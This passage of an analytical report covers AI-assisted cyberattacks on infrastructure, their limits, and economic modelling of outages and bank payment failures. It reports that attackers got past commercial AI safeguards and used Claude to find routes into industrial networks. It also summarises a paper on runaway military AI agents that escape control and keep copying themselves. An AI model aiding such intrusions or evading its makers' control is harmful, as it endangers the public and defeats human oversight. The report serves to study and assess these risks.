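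The clearest evidence about how much skill attackers need comes from one of four cases from May to August that CrowdStrike described. An attacker in Indonesia with limited technical knowledge collected more than 800 ready-made sets of instructions for Claude Code, mostly from public websites. According to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* (2026), a Russian-language summary, the attacker sometimes had to push the model to keep trying, but still broke into several Indonesian government domains and some private companies. All four attackers got past the safeguards of commercial models.

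According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026), CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that AI agents may be turning basic intrusions into a commodity. It also thought that within 12 months unskilled attackers might run campaigns as large as those of organised criminals or state-linked groups. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. The four cases are also unusual because the attackers had left their files open to anyone, as Fagerland's hackers had, which allowed CrowdStrike to study them. Attackers who protect their own systems are harder to observe, and nobody knows how much they use AI or how well.

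### How much of this is new

Most cybercrime still seems to need people. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tracks extortion cases, in which criminals typically steal or lock a victim's data and demand payment. It found no fully automated attacks among the incidents it analysed, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times article.

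Its count of extortion cases rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, an average of about 36% a year. There were about 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would be about 10,000, a rise of 41%. Extortion was therefore growing quickly before AI agents were in wide use, and the agents had not changed the trend much by September. The count stops just before most of the autumn campaigns, so it would not include a sharp rise since then.

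Criminals also have little reason to use the most advanced methods. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry virus in 2017, says in the same article that attackers don't get points for style. They won't pay to develop a new technique if they can get in with a *phishing* message, which tricks someone into giving away a password. *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) quotes Meyers making a similar point about AI, that it "hasn't come up with new attack paths". He thinks the difference is that AI can apply enormous computing power quickly and keep trying.

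Some trends attributed to AI began earlier. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the intrusions CrowdStrike saw that exploited publicly disclosed flaws came within 48 hours of the disclosure. CrowdStrike says this pattern predates the use of the most capable AI models to find flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026).

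Researchers disagree about whether attacks now run without people. Fagerland thinks his case shows agents carrying out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Rohit Nambiar, a researcher at Google, sees no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. They disagree partly about where an attack starts. In Fagerland's case, a person chose the type of victim and the goal, and the agents did the rest. Whether a person is involved at that stage makes little difference to the victim, but it matters more for estimates of the total danger, because the number of attacks still depends on how many people want to carry them out.

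In most attacks so far, AI has probably only sped up known methods, but those methods can do a lot of damage when an attacker can try them on every neglected system. Many systems have been safe mainly because nobody with the necessary skill thought they were worth a day's work. The FBI warned that ARTEX is particularly good at finding such systems, including supplier portals and old services that get less attention than a company's main applications. In the theft of customer data from South Korean banks that autumn, the attacker got into one bank through a service that let brokers check the progress of a loan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).

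A supplier can be an even better target, because one break-in may lead to many customers. The FBI cited an attack on users of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that involved more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers gained access to these accounts, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Because these reports conflict, the figure is not a confirmed count of break-ins.

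### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws first. Which side benefits more depends largely on how quickly repairs reach the machines that need them. The best recent example is PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites.

PHP's maintainers had known for two years about a weakness in what PHP leaves in memory when it runs out of space in the middle of a job. They did not think it urgent, and they had only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI and their own expertise to turn weaknesses of this kind into working attacks. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the same flaws independently. A Wiz researcher said that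 no attacker could have used the bug before, "at least, not a human one", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The case is an important exception to Meyers's view that AI has produced nothing new, although the work required skilled people as well as a model.

AI helped with the defence too. Wiz used models to test the fixes as well as the attacks, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare switched on a filter for all its customers, including free ones, about nine hours before the announcement on 21 October. PHP released its fixes the same day, about eleven weeks after Calif had a working attack.

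Amazon's decoy systems, which it runs to attract attackers, recorded attempts to use the flaws about four days before the announcement. Amazon could not say how the attackers had learned of them. The news may have leaked, but three teams had found the same flaws within a few months, so a fourth could plausibly have found them too. Keeping a flaw secret while preparing a repair becomes riskier when many people have models that could find it.

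After the announcement, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in 45 minutes, and soon millions. The PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack in the first few days. The American cybersecurity agency CISA later added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are using, and researchers recorded attackers running their own code on decoy machines, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. No major breach through PHP had come to light by then, but Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, warned that confirmed breaches usually surface weeks or months later.

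On the first day, the official patches for the PHP bug covered only version 8.2 and newer, which left out more than a third of PHP sites, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Tom's Hardware gives a higher figure, 73% of installations on versions without active support, probably because it counts machines or versions differently. Volunteers and companies began adapting the patches for some older versions, but by one estimate more than 800,000 machines ran versions that would never get a patch.

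Repairing a system can also interrupt its service. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the updates, and some Dutch and Finnish government sites also went down. American officials have linked hurried software updates to several other recent failures, including one that affected air traffic, according to Adevărul. An operator who cannot tolerate an interruption may reasonably delay an update, which leaves the system exposed for longer.

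Defenders may benefit more than attackers in the long run. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy expects AI to expose more old bugs, but thinks there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Each fix permanently removes a flaw from every machine that receives it. New software brings new flaws, but developers can use AI to check it before release. In the meantime, attackers have an advantage against organisations that update slowly or not at all, including many that run physical equipment.

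## How a break-in stops an essential service

An intruder who controls every office computer at a water company may still be unable to cut off the water supply. The company could lose its emails and customer records while the pumps keep running, because operational technology controls the pumps. To cause an outage, the intruder has to reach that equipment or alarm the owner into switching it off. After reaching it, the intruder still has to know which change will do harm, get past the safety devices and the staff who can run the plant by hand, and keep the service down long enough to matter. AI makes some of these obstacles easier to overcome. The table's last column contains judgements rather than measurements.

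| Obstacle | What stands in the way | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the equipment | Separate networks with few connections between them | A lot; agents are good at mapping networks |
| Understanding the process | Engineering knowledge, and the layout of the particular plant | A lot for common products, less for a unique plant |
| Safety devices | Alarms, software limits, mechanical valves and switches | Something for software, nothing for mechanical parts |
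| Manual operation | Staff who can work the equipment on site | Very little |
| Lasting effect | Repair crews, spare parts, backup supplies | A little, by making repeated attacks cheaper |

### From the office network to the machinery

Well-run plants allow only a few guarded connections between the office network and the equipment. In a campaign against Mexican government bodies that began in 2025, the AI model Claude helped an attacker look for such a connection at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey region. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude found a server linking the office network to industrial systems, recognised its importance without being briefed on such systems, and picked out its single-password login as a promising way in. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attempt failed and that Dragos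 found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational systems.

Many attackers can skip this step because the equipment is connected directly to the internet. In July 2026, hackers targeted more than 100 exposed American water systems. CPO Magazine's *CISA* (2026) reports that they commonly went through a *programmable logic controller* (PLC) attached to a mobile-phone modem. A PLC is a small industrial computer that runs machinery, and defending a company's office network does not protect a PLC that has its own modem.

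Sending a command to a controller is easy, but it is much harder to know which command will break something. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) illustrates this with an attack on an Israeli food producer. The intruder switched certain valves in its refrigeration system to manual and fixed them open, a choice that required an understanding of refrigeration. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors, which are built to handle gas, and destroyed them. The factory stopped for over a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026).

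Whoever wrote ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, apparently did not understand water treatment well. The code that spreads the program on USB sticks works, but the code meant to raise the chlorine level only adds a block of text to a settings file. An error elsewhere makes the program delete itself before it reaches that step.

Safety devices mostly protect people and machines rather than keep a service running. A mechanical relief valve opens at a certain pressure whatever the software does, so nobody can disable it over a network. But others work by stopping the plant. In 2017 intruders tampered with the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the controllers shut part of it down. An attacker has to defeat such devices to cause an explosion, but triggering them may be enough to cause an outage.

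If the controls fail, staff can often work the equipment by hand. In 2024 pro-Russian hackers changed pump settings at water facilities, turned off alarms and locked operators out with new passwords. A few tanks overflowed slightly, but most victims switched to manual control and quickly recovered, according to TechTarget's *U.S. warns of pro-Russian hacktivist attacks against OT systems*. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), an industrial security team, found that attacks on water, food and energy sites through exposed remote-access software most often caused only a temporary loss of remote control. A better AI model doesn't help an attacker much when staff can operate the equipment on site. Manual operation requires enough trained people nearby, though, and a company with few field staff could not cover all its sites at once.

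How long an outage must last to do harm depends on the service. Frozen food can spoil overnight. A home stays warm for some hours after the heating stops, but in January 2024 malware called FrostyGoop cut off heating in Ukraine for nearly two days in freezing weather. Help Net Security's *OT/ICS cyber threats escalate as geopolitical conflicts intensify* (2025) reports that the attack affected more than 600 apartment buildings.

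### Ukraine's power cuts and the Colonial Pipeline

In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies took over operators' computers and cut power by opening circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that let operators control the substations remotely. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour using software that could send commands to circuit breakers automatically.

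The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 needed no such knowledge. They locked office computers at the company, whose pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. There was no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company closed the pipeline as a precaution and kept it closed for about five days. Drivers faced fuel shortages and many panicked, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

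So the attack that required less skill stopped its service for much longer. The Ukrainian companies could see what was wrong and work around it, while Colonial had to make sure the pipeline was safe to run. AI probably helps most with attacks like the one on Colonial, since they need only ordinary hacking. But the attacker has little control over whether the service stops or for how long, because another owner might keep the pipeline open or reopen it the next day.

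### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at around 700 sites in France and made the units heat instead of cool. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but the hackers also hit small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that at least 15 fires broke out and that one supermarket owner thought the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros. ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* reports that some units passed 50°C. According to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026), the hackers had also disabled the automatic alerts, which presumably gave the food more time to spoil. Shoppers could go elsewhere, and nothing suggests that France ran short of food.

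Prosecutors say the hackers targeted controllers made by Danfoss and Dixell, according to The National's *Trail of Iran's fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (2026). The manufacturer of many of the units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Some owners may have exposed their controllers to the internet by following the instructions. The Dixell manuals told installers to make the controllers reachable from the internet and mentioned a private, encrypted connection only as an option, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* (2026). The manufacturer published safer advice on 14 October, two days after the attack. Suppliers' contracts also often require remote access for maintenance, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

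The same hackers interfered with Schneider Electric controllers at several small hydroelectric plants. The French authorities called the effects "moderate" but did not say how many plants were involved, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran*.

On 9 November France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian armed forces. It did so in a five-page report from a body that combines the national cybersecurity agency, the military cyber command and two intelligence services, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). Investigators had matched the computers behind the sabotage, and the pattern of the intrusion, to the unit's earlier operations. They had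 also found traces of Farsi, but these are easy to plant, so the match with earlier operations is better evidence. Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack at least two weeks before, which gives the conclusion some support, though neither Microsoft nor France has published enough for outsiders to check it.

Iran denies any role. France summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation and requested international arrest warrants for three men, including the alleged head of the Guards' cyber command. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot called the attack the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French territory.

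By then the November wave had struck, and the number of known victims later rose to more than 100 establishments in at least 11 countries. The hackers also reached cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service through an equipment supplier. They set stores that normally stay at -30°C to more than 110°C, according to a French newspaper quoted in ITPro's *French blood service hit by cyber attack* (2026). The blood service's own alarms and an on-call technician caught the rising temperature, and staff moved the stock in time. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026) reports that nothing was lost and that deliveries continued.

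The French accusation covers only the October attack. *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks*, in The Irish Times, reports that by late November nobody had officially blamed anyone for the second wave. Two Russia-aligned groups reportedly claimed responsibility for it in posts they later deleted. The security company Lupovis had also seen attempts to log in to Danfoss equipment from 20 October, through hosting services that Russian hackers had used before, though such services have many customers. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, thinks the targets look more Russian than Iranian and that another state could have hired Shahid Kaveh. If so, France may have correctly identified who carried out the October attack without knowing who ordered it.

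### What AI contributed

Shahid Kaveh, or at least hackers using one of its public names, had already tried using AI. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) reports that the company banned accounts that appeared to belong to the group of that name. The users had asked about industrial controllers, default passwords and possible targets, and sought help with code.

*Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports newer evidence from the security company Recorded Future. The group appears to have set up LiteLLM, a tool that gives access to many AI models through one interface, and computers probably linked to the group have communicated with servers that host Claude. Recorded Future believes that the group or an affiliate probably carried out both waves of refrigeration attacks, but it has not independently linked the group's computers to the attacks or established whether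 AI was used in them. An Israeli investigator suspects that AI helped Iranian hackers learn how to manipulate refrigeration equipment.

The security company Claroty once spent six months studying Danfoss refrigeration equipment by hand. Its executive Sean Tufts told Sabin that, with AI, the company recreated that research in 28 minutes for about $6. This matters because the need to understand the equipment is one of the obstacles that have kept sabotage rare. But the test favoured the AI, since Claroty's staff already knew what there was to find and could tell a right answer from a wrong one. The company also sells protection for such equipment. A beginner would probably need longer than 28 minutes, but even a hundred times the cost would be only $600.

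*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would help skilled attackers but not less skilled ones. Claroty's result suggests that weaker attackers may now benefit too, at least against a common product with a manual that a model can read. It doesn't show that they would benefit against a water plant with 40 years of undocumented alterations.

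The hackers probably did not need AI for the French attack. Raising a temperature takes much less engineering than choosing which valves will wreck a compressor. Attackers had also been practising on Israeli refrigeration since the spring, so whatever skill they had may have come from experience instead. Tufts himself thinks geopolitics has increased attacks on industrial equipment more than AI has.

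The evidence that attackers used AI is firmer in another case. In August five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that the attackers were mainly scouting and testing, and that the agencies had not confirmed destructive attacks.

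### How one failure causes others

Most essential services need electricity, and the grid needs some of them. Mobile-phone masts usually have backup batteries that last a few hours. When the batteries run out, repair crews find it harder to coordinate, which can prolong the power cut. In the April 2025 blackout across Spain and Portugal, which was not a cyberattack, many people lost their phone service as well as their power. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and hospitals need water for cleaning and dialysis. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel.

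A failure therefore tends to spread once it outlasts the backups. Two hours without power may cause little trouble beyond the grid, but two days could leave hospitals short of fuel and neighbourhoods short of water. This is why the speed of manual recovery mattered so much in Ukraine.

Shared suppliers also connect services, so a hospital with excellent security can still run short of blood if its supplier's security fails. The French blood service supplies some 1,900 health facilities. In January 2025 criminals attacked New York Blood Center Enterprises, which supplies about 200 hospitals, and it had to cancel some blood drives during a shortage, according to TechTarget's *Ransomware attack hits New York Blood Center Enterprises* (2025).

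Identical equipment also connects places that otherwise have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that two blood stores each have a one-in-100 chance of failing on a given night (an invented figure). If the causes are unrelated, both fail on one night in 10,000. If the only cause is a hacker who exploits the same model of controller at both stores, both fail on one night in 100, so the second store is almost useless as a backup. Repairs also take longer, because hundreds of owners need the same technicians and spare parts in the same week.

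Identical equipment removes much of the work of coordinating an attack on hundreds of targets. GovAI considered this coordination the hard part of a large attack on the grid. The hackers in France could learn one method and repeat it 700 times. Refrigeration is unusually suitable for this because a temperature setting means the same thing in every shop. A general-purpose controller, by contrast, may run a pump in one plant and a conveyor belt in another. An attacker could still switch off or lock thousands of these controllers, but could not cause a particular kind of damage everywhere with one command.

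### Could a military AI agent do it alone?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that AI agents built for cyberwarfare could cause a catastrophe if their makers lost control of them. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, is near the lower end of what they call a catastrophe.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim AI agents that carry out cyberattacks at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians gives a state leverage over its rivals. Unlike a runaway drone, which soon needs fuel and ammunition, a runaway software agent could keep operating by copying itself to other computers, dividing its model among them and replacing any parts that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar say that AI tools can already carry out nearly every stage of an attack with little or no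 human help, and that the main remaining task is to combine them.

The exception is the final stage, in which the attacker carries out the purpose of the break-in. They concede that this is the weakest link, and most of the obstacles to an outage arise there. Their worked example ends with an agent deleting an election commission's records, which avoids these obstacles because no valve has to move and no operator can take over by hand.

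They also answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile for the job. Network traffic follows published rules and carries labels that software can read, so an agent has less to misunderstand than a robot in a street. They add that two far simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. But those programs locked or destroyed data on ordinary computers. In an industrial network, an agent may be able to read from a label which stored number it is changing, but not which valve the number controls or what will happen to the plant when the valve opens.

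Their argument is more convincing on how long a disruption could last. After an ordinary attack, staff clean the computers and restart them. If hidden copies of an agent kept returning, operators might have to work by hand for weeks, and Dubber and Lazar point out that many lack the means to do so, mostly because of cost or misplaced confidence in their defences. An agent could also cause a shutdown without understanding the equipment, because some owners might keep a service closed if they no longer trusted their own network, as Colonial did for a few days.

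Such an agent would be hard to run, because a large model needs powerful chips, which few hijacked machines have, and a model divided among distant computers runs slowly. Dubber and Lazar regard these as engineering problems that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years. They may be right, but they do not estimate how many plants such an agent could stop, for how long, or how many people would die. They argue plausibly that the agent would be very hard to remove, but deaths on the scale of the tsunami would require long failures of power or water over a large area, and no cyberattack has come close to causing that.

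They recommend separate networks, equipment that people can run by hand, and backups that do not depend on a computer. These defences are worth having even if nobody ever builds such an agent. The French blood service had a modest defence of this kind, its own alarm, which worked when intruders had turned its supplier's controls against the service.

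## How a stopped service becomes an economic crisis

Most of the cost of an outage falls on people who do not run the service. *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, models an American power cut. In its mildest scenario, electricity companies lose $1.15 billion in sales, while business as a whole loses $60.9 billion. A power company therefore has much less to gain from better security than the country does.

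The loss has four parts. Firms fail to produce goods and services while the power, water or payments are off. Somebody has to repair or replace what was damaged, such as a burnt-out generator or spoiled food. Firms elsewhere lose money because a supplier or customer has stopped, even if their own services still work. Finally, people may lose confidence and, for example, postpone an investment or move to a more reliable supplier. Economists can measure the first two parts fairly well, but the other two are much harder to measure and may be larger.

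Adding up reported losses can overstate the damage to the economy. If a steelworks, a parts maker and a car factory all report lost sales, the same steel appears in all three figures. Sales that customers only postpone are not lost. A theft may not reduce the country's output, because the thief gains what the victim loses. One honest estimate of an event can therefore be several times larger than another.

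### The price of missing electricity

Economists measure the harm from power cuts using the *value of lost load*, which is the loss to users from each undelivered unit of electricity, or what they would pay to avoid it. Suppose an attack removes 40 gigawatts of supply, roughly what Great Britain uses on a winter day, for 24 hours. Users go without 960,000 megawatt-hours. If the value of lost load is $10,000 per megawatt-hour, they lose $9.6 billion before any knock-on effects.

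This example is illustrative, but the price is plausible. *Business Blackout* cites studies that put the value of lost electricity to industrial customers at $10,000 to $50,000 per megawatt-hour. Commercial firms would pay about twice as much as industrial ones to avoid an outage, and households lose the least per unit. In the two longer versions of the Lloyd's scenario, direct losses are about $6,200 per missing megawatt-hour, more than 50 times the electricity's sale price. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Counting the cost* found British estimates very uncertain and recommends using a range, because the value depends on who loses power, when, where and for how long.

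| Length of outage | Electricity not supplied | Loss at $10,000 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80,000 MWh | $0.8 billion |
| 24 hours | 960,000 MWh | $9.6 billion |
| 7 days | 6.72 million MWh | $67.2 billion |
| 14 days | 13.44 million MWh | $134.4 billion |

The table assumes that every hour costs the same, which is rarely true. The first few minutes can be the most expensive, because even a brief interruption may ruin a batch of chemicals or stop a production line that takes hours to restart. After that the hourly cost may fall for a while, because factories can make up lost output with extra shifts the following week and some shops can take cash.

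Losses can then rise again when batteries, fuel and stocks run out. A factory with three days of parts loses nothing on the second day of a supplier's outage, but may have to close on the fourth. Some firms also run out of money. A restaurant with two weeks' savings might survive a one-week blackout, but after three weeks it may never reopen, and its output is then lost long after the power returns.

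Power interruptions already cost the United States about $96 billion a year (range $36 billion to $156 billion), according to an estimate in *Business Blackout*. Interruptions of five minutes or less account for 67% of the total. The annual cost is close to the $100 billion of damage in GovAI's grid scenario, yet few people would call it a national crisis. The individual losses are small and spread across different times and places, and a victim can usually get help from somebody who still has power. A single attack that cost the same amount would be much harder to deal with.

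### What past incidents have cost

At the end of August 2025, hackers broke into Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, and production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) across more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. British car production fell by more than a quarter in September, which reduced the country's total output for the month. An attack on one firm can therefore affect national statistics, at least briefly, if the firm is large and many others depend on it.

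Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American insurers and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Criminals attacked it in February 2024, and many providers stopped receiving money for work they had already done. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. That figure excludes the providers' losses, which would have been worse if UnitedHealth had not advanced them about $9 billion.

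In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

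The 2017 NotPetya attack was probably the most expensive of the four incidents, and much of the damage fell on firms that had to replace thousands of wiped computers.

| Incident | Estimated cost | Who estimated it | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre | The carmaker and other British organisations |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth | The owner's costs only |
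| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Parametrix | Direct losses at the largest American companies |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | The White House | Total damage worldwide |

The order of the first three could easily change if someone counted the same things for each. All four still cost billions, and the most expensive cost about 0.01% of a year's world output. Any claim that a cyberattack could cause a national or global economic crisis therefore has to rely on models.

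### The Lloyd's scenarios

In the blackout scenario, attackers spend months planting malicious software in the control rooms of American power stations. They activate it on a hot July day. Protective equipment stops it at 57% of the infected control rooms, but it still damages 50 generators, and the failure spreads until 93 million people have no power. The affected region produces 32% of the country's economic output.

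Power comes back in stages, so the model measures the outage in "City-Days", each equal to one day without power for the whole region.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% have power | City-Days | Direct business loss | Loss of output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.78 | $60.9 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.08 | $130.2 billion | $544 billion |
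| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.83 | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion |

The direct loss is about $16 billion per City-Day in every version, so the model assumes that the fourteenth day adds as much direct loss as the first. The five-year loss is four times the direct loss in the mildest version and 4.6 times in the extreme one, so most of it comes from assumptions about how the economy reacts. The model removes all of the affected region's exports and half of its consumption and labour productivity for as long as the outage lasts, then traces the shock through the rest of the economy, including its effect on confidence. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) gives a simpler calculation for the same blackout. Losing 21% of output in 32% of the economy for one month costs about $100 billion, or 0.6% of a year's national output, before the effects spread.

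The extreme version costs ten times as much as GovAI's scenario, although nearly the same number of people lose power, because it has twice as many City-Days and adds five years of knock-on losses. At $16 billion a day, a week without power would cost about $113 billion, close to GovAI's $100 billion. The two models therefore give fairly similar costs for the blackout itself, and differ mainly in how long it lasts and how much of the aftermath they include.

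The trillion-dollar cost of the extreme version is spread over five years. The American economy produced about $18 trillion a year at the time, so the cost is about 1% of output over that period. The first few weeks would be far worse than this average, with closed ports, failed water pumps and no electronic payments across the region.

Lloyd's (2023) later published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts business worldwide. The estimated loss over five years is $3.5 trillion, a weighted average of three versions that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The average loss is $1.1 trillion for the United States, $470 billion for China and $200 billion for Japan. The announcement omits how long payments stop and how many banks lose access, so its figures are harder to check than those for the blackout.

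Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years, but also calls it a one-in-30-year event. These descriptions conflict, because a one-in-30-year event has a chance of about 3.3% in any one year and about 15% over five. The stated expected loss of $140 billion, which weights the losses by their probabilities, could therefore cover either one year or five, depending on which description is right. Lloyd's also runs an insurance market that sells cover against cyberattacks. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that British government research also considered a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

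### When a large bank cannot send payments

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have studied the financial route in more detail. American banks pay each other large sums through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Each payment moves *reserves*, the money banks hold in accounts at the Federal Reserve, from one bank to another. In 2018 Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it.

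Suppose hackers disable the computers that one of these five banks uses to send payments. Other banks can still pay it, because Fedwire adds the money to its account whether or not its own computers work, so reserves build up there that it cannot send out. As an example with invented figures, a second bank starts the day with $20 billion, expects $15 billion from the first and owes $30 billion to others. It would normally finish with $5 billion, but without the expected payment it is $10 billion short. It has to borrow the money or delay its own payments, and if it delays them, the banks it owes may run short as well.

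Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, tested this with the real payments of every working day in 2018. They removed one day's outgoing payments from one of the top five banks and recalculated every other bank's reserves at the end of that day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days. An impaired bank is unusually short of cash but has not necessarily failed.

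On average only 6% of the other banks became impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets, because the largest banks mostly pay each other. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered the share of assets to 31%. The effects also varied by region. In Ohio, the impaired banks held an average of 53% of deposits.

The researchers then let banks react by hoarding cash. Each bank stopped paying for the rest of the day once its payments exceeded its receipts by more than at any other moment that year. Hoarding only slightly increased the number of impaired banks, since a bank that stops paying protects its own reserves. But between 5% and 35% of the day's payments, by value, did not take place. Most of the missing payments were transfers between banks, which may be easier to settle later than wages or suppliers' bills.

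The shortage grows if the attacked bank stays offline. The other banks together would need $122 billion on the first day to get back to the impairment threshold, and about $1 trillion by the fifth, when the impaired banks would hold almost 60% of bank assets. Most of the missing cash would still be in the attacked bank's account, and the Federal Reserve could lend the other banks the full $1 trillion until the attacked bank recovered. The loans would equal about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time, but such lending is part of a central bank's job. The simulation leaves out this lending and assumes that the other banks keep paying as usual for all five days.

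Lending would be much less effective if the attacker had corrupted the bank's records, because nobody would know which customers the money belonged to. If the missing payments became permanent losses, some affected banks would lose more than a third of their core capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do.

An attacker can also choose the target and the day, a difference from bad weather that Eisenbach, Lee and Kovner (2025) stress. In the simulation, attacks on dates when payments are known to be heavy did about 11% more damage, and attacks on the worst possible day for each bank did 63% more. Identifying that worst day would require detailed knowledge of the bank's payments and those of its partners. An intruder with AI agents could probably learn a bank's payment patterns faster, since the agents are good at reading through large amounts of stolen data.

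The attacker may not need to break into a giant bank. When Eisenbach and colleagues disabled all the large and medium-sized customers of one technology supplier in a simulation, the share of bank assets affected rose to 60%. On 23 of the 250 working days, disabling a well-chosen group of small American banks could have impaired one of the top five, and the smallest group needed averaged 24 banks. Breaking into 24 banks at once used to take a large team. AI agents now let one hacker attack that many targets, although breaking into a company's website is much easier than stopping a bank's payments.

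The simulation uses data from 2018, and banks' reserves and payments have changed since then. It also cannot show how much production would stop, because the data don't show what most of the payments were for. It gives a good account of how a cash shortage would spread among banks, but only a rough idea of the harm to everyone else.

International bodies had raised similar concerns before models such as Mythos Preview appeared. In April 2024 the International Monetary Fund warned that extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, but noted that no incident had yet threatened the financial system as a whole. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, listed cyberattacks and reliance on a few technology suppliers among the ways AI could make finance less stable. These match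 the two weaknesses in the New York simulation. Business leaders have since become more worried too. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, harmful outcomes of AI rose 25 places to fifth among the risks of the next ten years, according to The Jakarta Post. The survey measures opinion, so it is weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

### Why the Binance theft caused no general crisis

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft in history. The theft is a useful test of how a shock spreads because the loss was large, sudden and public.

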